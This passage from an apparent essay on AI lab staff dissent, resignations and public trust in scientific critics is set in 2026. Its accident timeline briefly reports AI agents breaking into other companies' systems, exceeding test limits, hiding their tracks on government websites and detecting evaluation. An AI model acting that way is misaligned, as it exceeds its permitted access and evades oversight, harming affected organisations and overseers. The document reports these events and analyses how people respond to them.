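The drafters also chose words that people with different fears could accept. Micah Carroll of OpenAI worried that new models were arriving too quickly for safety work to keep up, and thought an indefinite ban might become necessary. Another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping and wanted only to manage the pace. Mowshowitz thinks the letter was deliberately vague about the dangers, and he approves because a blunter text would have attracted fewer names. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, called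 it soft-pedalling. He said that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would not open their statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. The 1,324 signatures therefore show wide support for preparing to slow down, but they are much weaker evidence of how many employees wanted their own lab to do it.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them would be better off holding back together, but each is better off pressing on whatever the others do. Employees who believe this have a reason to petition Washington instead of their own managers, and their managers have a reason to praise the petition without slowing down.

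### The September resignations

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic in early September. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Nolan quotes his complaint that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first".

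Two people still at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026) notes that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low. Samuel Marks, who had rebuked xAI in 2025 over its missing safety report, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

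Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about a week before Coxon's post, which prompted him to explain his departure sooner than he had planned. Benton (2026), *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every lab to spend too little on safety, and that companies that agreed with each other to hold back could face antitrust suits. His main complaint is that outsiders cannot see what is happening inside the labs, so a lab could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". He wanted the labs to disclose how fast their models were improving, report near-misses as well as accidents, and submit to independent assessment against minimum standards. He was joining METR, a non-profit that evaluates the dangers of advanced models, to work on this.

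Josh Engels, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, announced on 13 September that he was going to METR too. Liu (2026) reports in the Chinese-language article *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* that he had turned down jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI. Engels said, "There are no adults in the room." He put the chance of losing control of AI above 20 per cent and thought recent models were becoming less well aligned.

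In the same week, Amodei called for control over the pace of frontier development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Amodei expected that within six to twelve months large groups of AI agents might take over much of the complex work people do on the internet. He had signed the July letter six weeks earlier, so Coxon cannot have introduced him to the idea of pacing, but the resignation may have affected when he spoke and how strongly. In November Amodei published a legislative plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. He still opposed a general pause.

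David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. On 8 October, Bengio published his letter urging others to leave. Coxon, Benton, Engels and Robinson had already left, so the letter cannot have prompted their departures.

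### Fame and inside knowledge

Coxon had no major prize or long career, yet his post drew an enormous audience. Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity was already well known, and Hubinger's was similar. The audience was therefore responding to something other than the number or the fame of the person giving it.

Coxon did not reveal a hidden danger either. In an interview reported by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had been at the company for only four months. He described models that detect when they are being tested as a daily part of the job, but the labs themselves had published research on this.

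Coxon, Hubinger and Marks could testify to what people inside the labs believed. Many outsiders suspected that companies talked about extinction to make their products sound powerful, and Coxon wrote that "This is not a marketing stunt". Even an eminent university professor cannot settle whether the warnings are sincere, because professors do not hear what the companies' staff tell one another in private. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers had found that the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when the question mentioned losing control of AI, but most of the people in such a survey do not build the most advanced models.

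By Calvert's reasoning, Coxon's finances also made his warning more persuasive. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep, and said he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which could profit from damage to Anthropic's reputation, but he accused OpenAI too. Hubinger and Marks took a different risk by agreeing with him while still working at Anthropic.

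Similar earlier warnings attracted less notice. Nolan observes that several researchers had resigned from AI labs in recent years, predicting catastrophe. Coxon had the support of colleagues who stayed, and he spoke after a summer in which models broke into other companies' systems. Benton had more direct experience of safety work and had already left, yet Coxon became the public face of the protest. Expertise in the subject does not seem to have determined who got attention.

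No lab changed course after the laureates' call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their employees' letter almost at once. But the employees asked for much less, and they addressed the government. A fair test of which group has more influence would need both to make the same request of the same company.

Bengio and Hinton's fame may have indirectly made it easier for younger people to speak, because the two had spent years making it respectable for AI researchers to talk about extinction. Nobody has measured this effect. In October, Bengio quoted the little-known Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and focused on their work, because Coxon had worked alongside them.

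### What scarce researchers obtained

Researchers whom a lab cannot do without can also influence it without persuading the public. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* on what a small group of them had achieved. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from fighting regulation and the candidates who supported it to working with state legislators. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California.

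Brockman's donation is the best of these examples because the researchers objected to one particular group and he then withheld the money from it. But he conceded little, since he kept the $25 million and gave up only whatever political influence it would have bought. He may also have had other reasons, because accidents over the summer had made it riskier for an AI executive to finance a campaign against regulation.

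Employees have a reason to exaggerate their influence, and OpenAI has a reason to play it down, because a company that admits giving way invites more demands. A spokesperson told Curi that OpenAI welcomed internal debate, but that its policy positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology and how fast capabilities were advancing. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. This complaint is useful evidence because the source plainly didn't want to flatter the researchers, though they may have wanted to embarrass OpenAI's managers. A White House official called OpenAI an incredible partner.

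People close to the companies gave Curi a third explanation, that executives had decided some regulation was inevitable and wanted to shape it. This could explain the Illinois and California bills even if staff applied no pressure. Staff pressure could also have contributed, if managers who already expected a law found that supporting it pleased their researchers.

Dissenting employees had influence even without a Nobel Prize, because top researchers are scarce. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top research talent.

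Unhappy staff can also slow a company down even if they don't agree on any demand. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late in August, and that some people at the company blamed this partly on low morale. DeepMind had been through a wave of employee protest and several prominent departures. But some of its top researchers, including a co-leader of Gemini, had gone to competing labs, and may have sped up the work there.

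### Dismissals at OpenAI, and evaluators let in

On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers. *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (The Straits Times, 2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, citing the Wall Street Journal. In a statement to CBS News, OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on confidential material and "the trust essential to our work" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The information allegedly went to an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Sinkewicz (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

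All three had posted about the dangers of AI in the preceding weeks. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 per cent, and Wang had warned about rushing towards recursive self-improvement. Korbak wrote on 11 September of being unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, and was dismissed by the company 20 days later.

The timing is suspicious but does not prove retaliation. About 350 OpenAI employees had signed the July letter, including some of the company's most senior scientists, and many others spoke freely on X. A lab also has good reasons to guard information about its models, because some of it could help an attacker. Outsiders cannot judge OpenAI's explanation without knowing what the three passed on and how dangerous it was to share.

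Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals showed staff that they might be fired for giving an evaluator facts without permission. Staff could still publish their opinions at less risk, but outsiders can get opinions from Bengio or Hinton and need employees for the facts.

The labs soon began to provide some of those facts officially. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organisations could publish independently, though OpenAI could remove confidential information and ask for delays.

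This is close to what Benton had asked for in September, and the dissenters can reasonably claim some credit. But the White House accord of 29 September also called for an external auditor at each company, so by October a lab that refused to admit outsiders would have disappointed the president as well as its own staff. Admitting evaluators is also one of the easy concessions that the cost formula predicts.

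### Accidents as an alternative explanation

Most of these events followed the break-outs by the labs' own models, which may have caused both the dissent and the concessions.

| 2026 | Accidents and official pressure | Dissent | What the labs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; Anthropic's incidents follow | Staff letter (28 July) | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse the letter |
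| August | Outside testers report further incidents | Benton leaves Anthropic | OpenAI discloses a two-week halt to some training, then starts on a stronger model (28 August) |
| September | Federal and state investigations of OpenAI | Coxon and Engels leave | Anthropic discloses a training pause; Amodei calls for a slowdown; OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra; six companies sign the White House accord |
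| October | Report that OpenAI's agents hid their tracks on government websites | Robinson has left; Bengio's letter (8 October) | OpenAI dismisses three researchers; Anthropic admits METR |
| November | California sues OpenAI | Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues | OpenAI admits four evaluators |

The government was intervening even before the July letter. Fortune (2026) reports that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found its models going beyond the limits of their tests. Even without the July letter, the government's actions and the testing incidents would have given executives plenty of reason to be careful.

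Nolan describes the training pauses as partly a response to the rising concern behind the July staff letter, but the accidents alone are enough to explain them. OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Even if the letter helped bring about the pause, it did not stop OpenAI from starting on a stronger system within weeks.

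The effects of accidents and dissent are hard to separate because the accidents also influenced the dissenters. Benton, Engels and Marks all cited them. If break-outs alarm both researchers and executives, researchers will resign and executives will slow down at about the same time, even if no executive listens to a researcher. But executives might have treated a break-out as a technical fault to fix quietly if their researchers had not been outraged. In that case, the accident had its effect through the staff, and crediting the accident alone would understate their influence.

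An investigator could tell these cases apart by comparing labs that had similar accidents but different levels of dissent. Google's models also had incidents, and its staff signed the July letter at about a fifth of Anthropic's rate, so Google's internal records of what it trained and when would make a useful comparison. Changes that had little to do with the accidents are also informative. Brockman's researchers told him to stop financing a particular political group, which an accident such as a hacked website would not have prompted him to do. His decision to stop is better evidence of their influence than the pauses are, although it did not change how OpenAI trains its models.

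### The argument about leaving

Bengio concedes in his letter that employees who stay at the labs have "real reasons to continue", above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety work inside the labs is failing to slow the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the labs' main aim of getting the next model ready to ship. He also rejects the argument that a responsible company must reach recursive self-improvement before China or a careless rival, because he thinks neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build such AI safely. He appeals to staff because they could act at once, while he doubts that governments will act in time.

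A year earlier, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued for joining a lab when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic decide what character its Claude models should have. His opinion of the industry is hardly more favourable than Bengio's. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gives AI a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, writes that Anthropic might play a part in this, and believes that no company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He still thinks the world is better with Anthropic in it, though he is less sure of this than he would like.

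Carlsmith's argument does not depend on that judgement. He distinguishes the effect of a company from the effect of one more person working there, and thinks people can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. He also thinks slowing AI down is not enough, because somebody has to use the time gained to learn how to make the systems safe. Employees can help slow it down too, because a lab is more likely to set an example in how it tests for danger, present credible evidence of what it finds, and support regulation if some of its staff press for it.

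Carlsmith also sets out many of the arguments against his joining Anthropic. Safety researchers are already concentrated there, which could make them think alike and hesitate to criticise the company. His job could distort what he believes and what he feels free to say, and outsiders might take his presence as an endorsement. Before joining, he agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and he said that being unable to write freely would be a strong reason to leave.

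Readers of Carlsmith's essay pressed him hardest about money. One argued that a person who judges whether Claude is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by finding that it isn't. An Anthropic employee replied that the shares had never consciously influenced such decisions, and another reader answered that people do not notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real but kept the equity for the time being, citing the good he could do by donating it, his family, and his own security. Coxon's resignation ten months later addressed the same conflict at greater financial cost.

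In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led a research infrastructure team there, describes a distortion of judgment that would persist even if nobody owned shares. It begins with a sincere belief that Anthropic is more responsible than its competitors. People who believe this will think that keeping Anthropic ahead is good for the world, so they can more easily justify compromises on safety that keep it ahead. Zarkesh thinks this is how a company that once doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

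An employee who came to think better of OpenAI would have less reason to help Anthropic beat it, and so has an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Zarkesh found the possibility of having made the world worse deeply unsettling, and says they saw the extent of their motivated reasoning only after leaving. Bengio admits to much the same thing in his letter.

This is a serious objection to Carlsmith, who relies on his own future judgement to decide when to leave. It also applies to people who have left. Someone who gave up a large salary on principle would find it painful to conclude that the sacrifice was useless, and will tend to notice evidence that it was right. In the same letter, however, Zarkesh credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including letting evaluators in, delaying its next frontier pretraining run and moving many researchers to safety work. Zarkesh also asks former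 colleagues to trust competitors more, and does not ask them to resign.

### How departures could change a lab

Benton writes that many safety researchers feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place.

A hypothetical lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are cautious enough to object if a manager proposes skipping a safety test. An appeal to resign persuades 50 of the cautious researchers and 8 of the others to leave. The lab fills all 58 posts, but people who apply after reading the appeal tend to be less worried, and only 3 of the recruits are cautious. The lab still has 1,000 researchers, but only 153 of them are cautious.

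Suppose five researchers, chosen at random, review each proposal to skip a test, and a single objection stops it. Before the departures, the chance that nobody would object was 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Afterwards it is 0.847⁵, or about 44 per cent. The lab is now more likely to skip tests, although no one who works there has changed their mind. The Zurich experiments on immoral work give some reason to expect this pattern.

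Leaving could still be the better choice if the people who left gained some influence over the lab from outside. Say they join an evaluator that stops a fraction *c* of the proposals that would otherwise go ahead. The lab then skips fewer tests than it did before they left if

0.44 × (1 − *c*) < 0.33

so the evaluator has to stop about a quarter of them. An evaluator that sees only finished models, or that can publish a complaint but not delay a decision, might well stop fewer. If it works equally well at four similar labs, only one of which lost staff, it needs to stop only about 8 per cent for the four together to be safer than before.

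The answer changes a great deal if managers usually ignore objections. If an objection stops a proposal only one time in five, most proposals go ahead whoever is on the panel, and the evaluator at a single lab need stop only 2.4 per cent of them to make up for the departures. Much of the disagreement between Bengio and Carlsmith is about how often managers act on objections. Bengio thinks safety staff are changing too little to justify staying, while Carlsmith expects a lab like Anthropic to listen often enough. Outsiders cannot observe this rate, and employees who could estimate it have the biases that Zarkesh describes.

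The example also leaves out any delay to the lab's work. Fifty-eight departures might set it back by months if the people were hard to replace, but the benefit is smaller if they go to a competitor. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60 per cent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, according to figures in Fortune. Benton and Engels did not join any of these companies, and METR's new access to Anthropic and OpenAI gives its staff some chance of influencing both. Someone who joins LawZero affects the labs only if LawZero produces a safer way to build AI that the labs adopt or a government requires.

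Researchers who leave together and say what would bring them back put more pressure on managers than the same number who leave one by one over a year, because the managers know what to offer. A researcher who resigns today cannot refuse to run a more dangerous experiment next year, or report it to the authorities. But anyone who stays in order to refuse later has to recognise when to do so, among colleagues who may see nothing wrong. One precaution is to write down beforehand what would be reason enough to leave, and to give the list to a friend who doesn't work in AI.

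## Whom people believe: experiments and surveys on scientists who criticise

Millions of people saw Jacob Coxon's resignation post, but nobody knows how many believed it. Someone who hears such a warning may agree with it, think better or worse of the person who gave it, or do something that changes how a company behaves. These effects are easy to confuse, but each can happen without the others. For example, a voter can agree that AI is moving too fast and still distrust Hinton, and companies may not change what they do in response to either of them. Researchers have run experiments that measured agreement and trust, but none of these also measured what a company did.

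### What advocacy costs a scientist

Scientists often fear they will lose credibility if they take sides. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether this happens, and they published the results in 2017. According to a team member's article in The Conversation, they asked 1,235 American adults to read a short biography of Dave Wilson, an invented climate scientist, and one Facebook post by him. The post came in six versions, ranging from plain information to support for a particular policy.

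Wilson's credibility held up when he discussed policy options, urged people to act, or recommended limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It fell only when he called for new nuclear power stations, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Readers apparently objected to that policy rather than to advocacy in general. Only about 200 people read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of credibility. Wilson also attacked nobody, so his case is a poor guide to how people react to personal remarks such as Hinton's about AI executives.

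The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden a month before the 2020 presidential election. The economist Floyd Zhang later recruited 4,260 people and randomly assigned them to read about either the endorsement or the journal's new visual design. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* less, thought it less well informed and more biased, and were less willing to read its articles on Covid-19, as Zhang reports in *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, describe the fall in trust in *Nature* as large and the fall in trust in American scientists as considerably smaller. Biden supporters' trust in the journal hardly rose, and the endorsement did little to change anyone's opinion of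 the candidates.

A scientist who criticises OpenAI is in a position more like Wilson's than *Nature*'s, as long as AI does not divide the political parties. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 Americans in October 2025 found no such divide, although Republicans and Democrats differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and if the parties take opposing positions, a scientist could lose the trust of half the audience by repeating a demand that used to offend almost nobody.

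### Whether it matters who gives the warning

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested whether people are more easily persuaded when they think an expert wrote an argument. In the experiment, 1,601 people read arguments about policies such as making social media companies liable for what their users post. The researchers told some readers that a policy expert had written the text, told others that an AI model had, and gave the rest no author. The arguments moved support for the policies by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the label made no detectable difference. The researchers deliberately chose policies on which people had weak opinions, which gave the labels the best chance of having an effect.

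This suggests that Hinton's name adds less to a well-argued letter than its organisers might hope. But Hinton has a Nobel Prize, unlike an anonymous policy expert, and these readers had a full argument to judge for themselves. Someone who hears only that AI has a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity has little to go on except who said it. Even then, the speaker's identity may have little effect. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Ladak and Caviola in which telling people that experts considered an AI sentient, meaning able to feel, had only a modest effect on how sentient they thought it was.

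In July 2026 the research firm Engagious tested warnings from executives on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened. Participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

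The comparison is loose because Engagious had no control group and also rewrote other parts of the script between the two rounds, for instance by admitting that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Still, by Calvert's reasoning about biased advisers, executives who call their own products deadly should have persuaded the conservatives too. But *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) recounts that cynics treat such warnings as advertising, or as an attempt by big companies to shut out small ones. Professors are harder to suspect of promoting OpenAI, but Engagious tested none. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly attributes the same AI warning to a scientist, an executive or a former employee.

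The subject of a warning may matter as much as the speaker. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health raised public concern more than those about extinction, the subject Hinton and Bengio have mostly chosen.

A live audience can be easier to persuade. Before and after a public event at Harvard in March 2026, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports. These people had chosen to attend and were already very worried; AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. The attendees may also have raised their estimates because they could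 tell what the speakers hoped to hear, and there was no later survey to show whether the change lasted.

### Public trust in scientists and executives

Americans trust AI scientists less than they trust other scientists. On a five-point scale, people surveyed for the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania rated the trustworthiness of AI scientists at 2.97, compared with about 3.6 for scientists in general and 3.62 for climate scientists. According to ScienceBlog, AI scientists scored lower still, 2.67, on whether they share the public's values, and their ratings hardly changed between 2024 and 2025.

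Many respondents probably pictured the people who build AI for companies rather than those who criticise them, so this result is probably less bad for Bengio and Hinton than it looks. Polls about independent scientists find more trust. In June 2026, 54 per cent of Americans said they trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, more than any other group in the poll. The figure was 41 per cent for state governments and 36 per cent for Congress. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 13 per cent trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot" and 34 per cent did not trust them at all.

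Independence appears to help a critic, but these figures do not show that scientists are four times as trusted as executives. The scientists' 54 per cent includes people who answered "some", while the executives' 13 per cent does not. Counted the same way, the executives' figure would be between 13 and 54 per cent, since no group did better than the scientists. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, also found that university researchers were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, although one in five Americans trusted nobody.

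The public agrees with much of what the critics say. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. It found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent thought it too slow. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But a September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. They therefore agree more clearly with Bengio's request for licences than with his call for a ban on superintelligence.

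None of these polls shows that scientists persuaded anyone. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, fell to 31 per cent in 2025 and rose to 39 per cent in 2026. Hinton and Bengio gave much the same warnings throughout, so something else must have caused at least part of the fall and the later rise. People may have been reacting to their own use of chatbots, to news about jobs, or to data centres near their homes.

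Agreement on this scale does not guarantee action either. When 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump handled it, he was still resisting a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

### Whether the famous critics speak for their field

Hinton and LeCun disagree in public about whether AI could wipe out humanity, and audiences are bad at judging from such disagreements how far experts in general agree. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler told participants how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some also read comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing issues on which the experts largely agreed from issues on which they were split, even though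 they had also seen the full count. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Most people who watch Hinton debate LeCun have never seen a count of what other AI researchers think, so they are even more likely than Koehler's participants to assume an even split.

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the best-known survey, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, conducted in 2024. The 1,580 respondents had all published at leading AI conferences and journals. Alexander reports that 72 per cent of them wanted society to give safety research higher priority. Over half put the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10 per cent or more, so Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is close to the middle of the field. Most respondents were academics with no company affiliation,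 which makes it hard to dismiss their answers as marketing.

People who did not reply to the survey may think differently. AI Impacts' summary of the 2024 results gives no response rate, but the 2023 round, which used nearly the same method, had 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, or 15 per cent (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). If the rate was the same in 2024, the 72 per cent who wanted more safety research make up only about 11 per cent of everyone invited. For a majority of everyone invited to want more safety research, at least 46 per cent of those who did not reply would have to want it too.

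They probably do. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the invitation did not mention risk and that the project paid respondents, so that people without strong feelings would take part too. In 2023 only 10.3 per cent said that the social effects of machines smarter than humans had been a particular interest of theirs. If the proportion was the same in 2024, and everyone in that group wanted more safety research, about 69 per cent of the other respondents must have wanted it too. In 2023 the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent both for respondents who had given the subject little or no thought and for everyone else.

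Some researchers also suspect that AI Impacts' funding influenced how the 2023 survey framed its questions on extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that the group received money from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that has financed campaigns about the dangers of AI. Grace replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so the project has little reason to please any particular donor. This objection applies less to the question about priorities, because it does not ask anyone to estimate the probability of human extinction.

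Researchers at University College London surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and got answers that sounded much more relaxed. Of those surveyed, 54 per cent thought that AI had more benefits than risks and 9 per cent thought the reverse, according to Tech Brew (2025). Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 per cent named an existential threat as their greatest worry, fewer than named misuse or misinformation. According to AI Impacts, only 4 per cent of those invited responded, so this survey is at even greater risk of non-response bias.

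The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can expect AI to do more good than harm, worry most about misinformation because it is happening now, and still see a 10 per cent chance of extinction. But newspapers could honestly draw opposite headlines from the two surveys. Someone who cites the 72 per cent to show that the field agrees with Hinton should add that only four in ten of the London respondents opposed developing AI as fast as possible.

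Opinion may have hardened since then. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That group includes both people who want a somewhat slower pace and people who want the labs to close. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, a survey conducted in several rounds that is meant to refine a group's judgement, in which 272 experts took part in late 2025. They assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI's risks to the companies that develop general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-makers. Bengio also demands that both take responsibility for these risks.

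These surveys support the critics' account of the problem better than their proposed remedies. A researcher who wants more safety research may think the labs are the best place to do it, and so disagree with Bengio's appeal to leave them. The physicists polled on missile defence drew a similar distinction. A pollster would have to ask AI researchers directly about resignations to learn whether they agree with Bengio.

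The surveys also suggest that the famous critics followed opinion in their field on safety research as much as they led it. The share of respondents who wanted such research to have higher priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2022, according to Grace (2022). It later reached 72 per cent, but most of the rise came before 2023, when Hinton left Google and Bengio began campaigning. Stuart Russell had been warning about AI for years by then and may have persuaded some colleagues, but advances in the technology may also have changed minds.

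## Personal attacks, factions and the alternative of expert panels

In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton told a London newspaper that Britain's growing dependence on a few American AI companies was dangerous, particularly because of the character of the people running them. He named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and said, "I wouldn't buy a used car from any of them" (Koopman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' takes aim at Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg*).

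Hinton also discussed the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student, sat on the board and helped organise the dismissal. Hinton told Koopman that Sutskever had "a strong moral compass" and little talent for political manipulation, and that Altman was the exact opposite. Hinton said he would have fired Altman too, but joked that he would have waited until after a funding round.

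In his October letter, Bengio accuses the labs of neglecting safety research. Someone with access to their budgets could check that accusation, but not Hinton's remark about the used car.

### Judging the people in charge

Critics still have a good argument for making such judgements. A few people can decide what a frontier lab trains and releases, and little in the law or the companies' own rules stops them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell which internal body could halt a release against the executives' wishes. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. Outsiders who cannot inspect a company depend on what its executives tell them, so the executives' honesty matters a great deal.

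Formal governance sometimes includes judgements of character as well. Before someone can run a bank, British regulators must be satisfied that they are "fit and proper", and they consider the person's honesty and reputation. But the regulators publish their criteria, and a rejected candidate can respond to the case against them and appeal to a tribunal.

Hinton named no broken promise or false statement in his remark about Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg. The three men therefore had nothing specific to answer, and readers who had never met them could only decide whether to trust him. He also treated them as a group, although their companies have very different safety records.

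Hinton's opinion of Altman's 2023 dismissal also reflects an old loyalty to Sutskever, his former student. The two founded a company with another student, Alex Krizhevsky, and sold it to Google in 2013 for $44 million. On winning the Nobel Prize in 2024, Hinton said he was particularly proud that one of his students had fired Altman. He probably knows Sutskever's character much better than Altman's. Sutskever now runs a competing AI company, Safe Superintelligence.

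OpenAI's new board later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to the company's summary, the firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, but that Altman's conduct did not require removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders have only the company's one-paragraph verdict and Hinton's one-sentence verdict, without the evidence for either.

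The dismissal also shows how hard it is to act on a judgement of character, because irreplaceable staff can protect an executive as well as restrain one. The board used its legal power to remove Altman, but more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

If Altman had not returned to OpenAI, his successor would have inherited the power to override the Safety Advisory Group. Pressure on a leader ends when the leader leaves, but the rules that made the leader dangerous may remain. Critics who want lasting change would do better to oppose the override power.

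Scientists who make personal attacks can also lose part of their audience. In October Hinton called President Trump "a corrupt, senile felon", according to Constantin. Trump's supporters trusted *Nature* less after it endorsed Joe Biden, and an insult to Trump is likely to offend them more than an endorsement of his opponent.

Hinton can also criticise a company without judging anybody's character. Later in November he told a television reporter that it was good that Anthropic warned of the dangers of its technology, but that he was not convinced by its argument for pressing on in case China got there first. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) quotes him asking whether a worried researcher should join the most careful company and hope it wins, or try to slow everything down. Anthropic can answer his doubt about its argument with evidence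 about China, and a listener can judge the answer.

### Hinton's record as a forecaster

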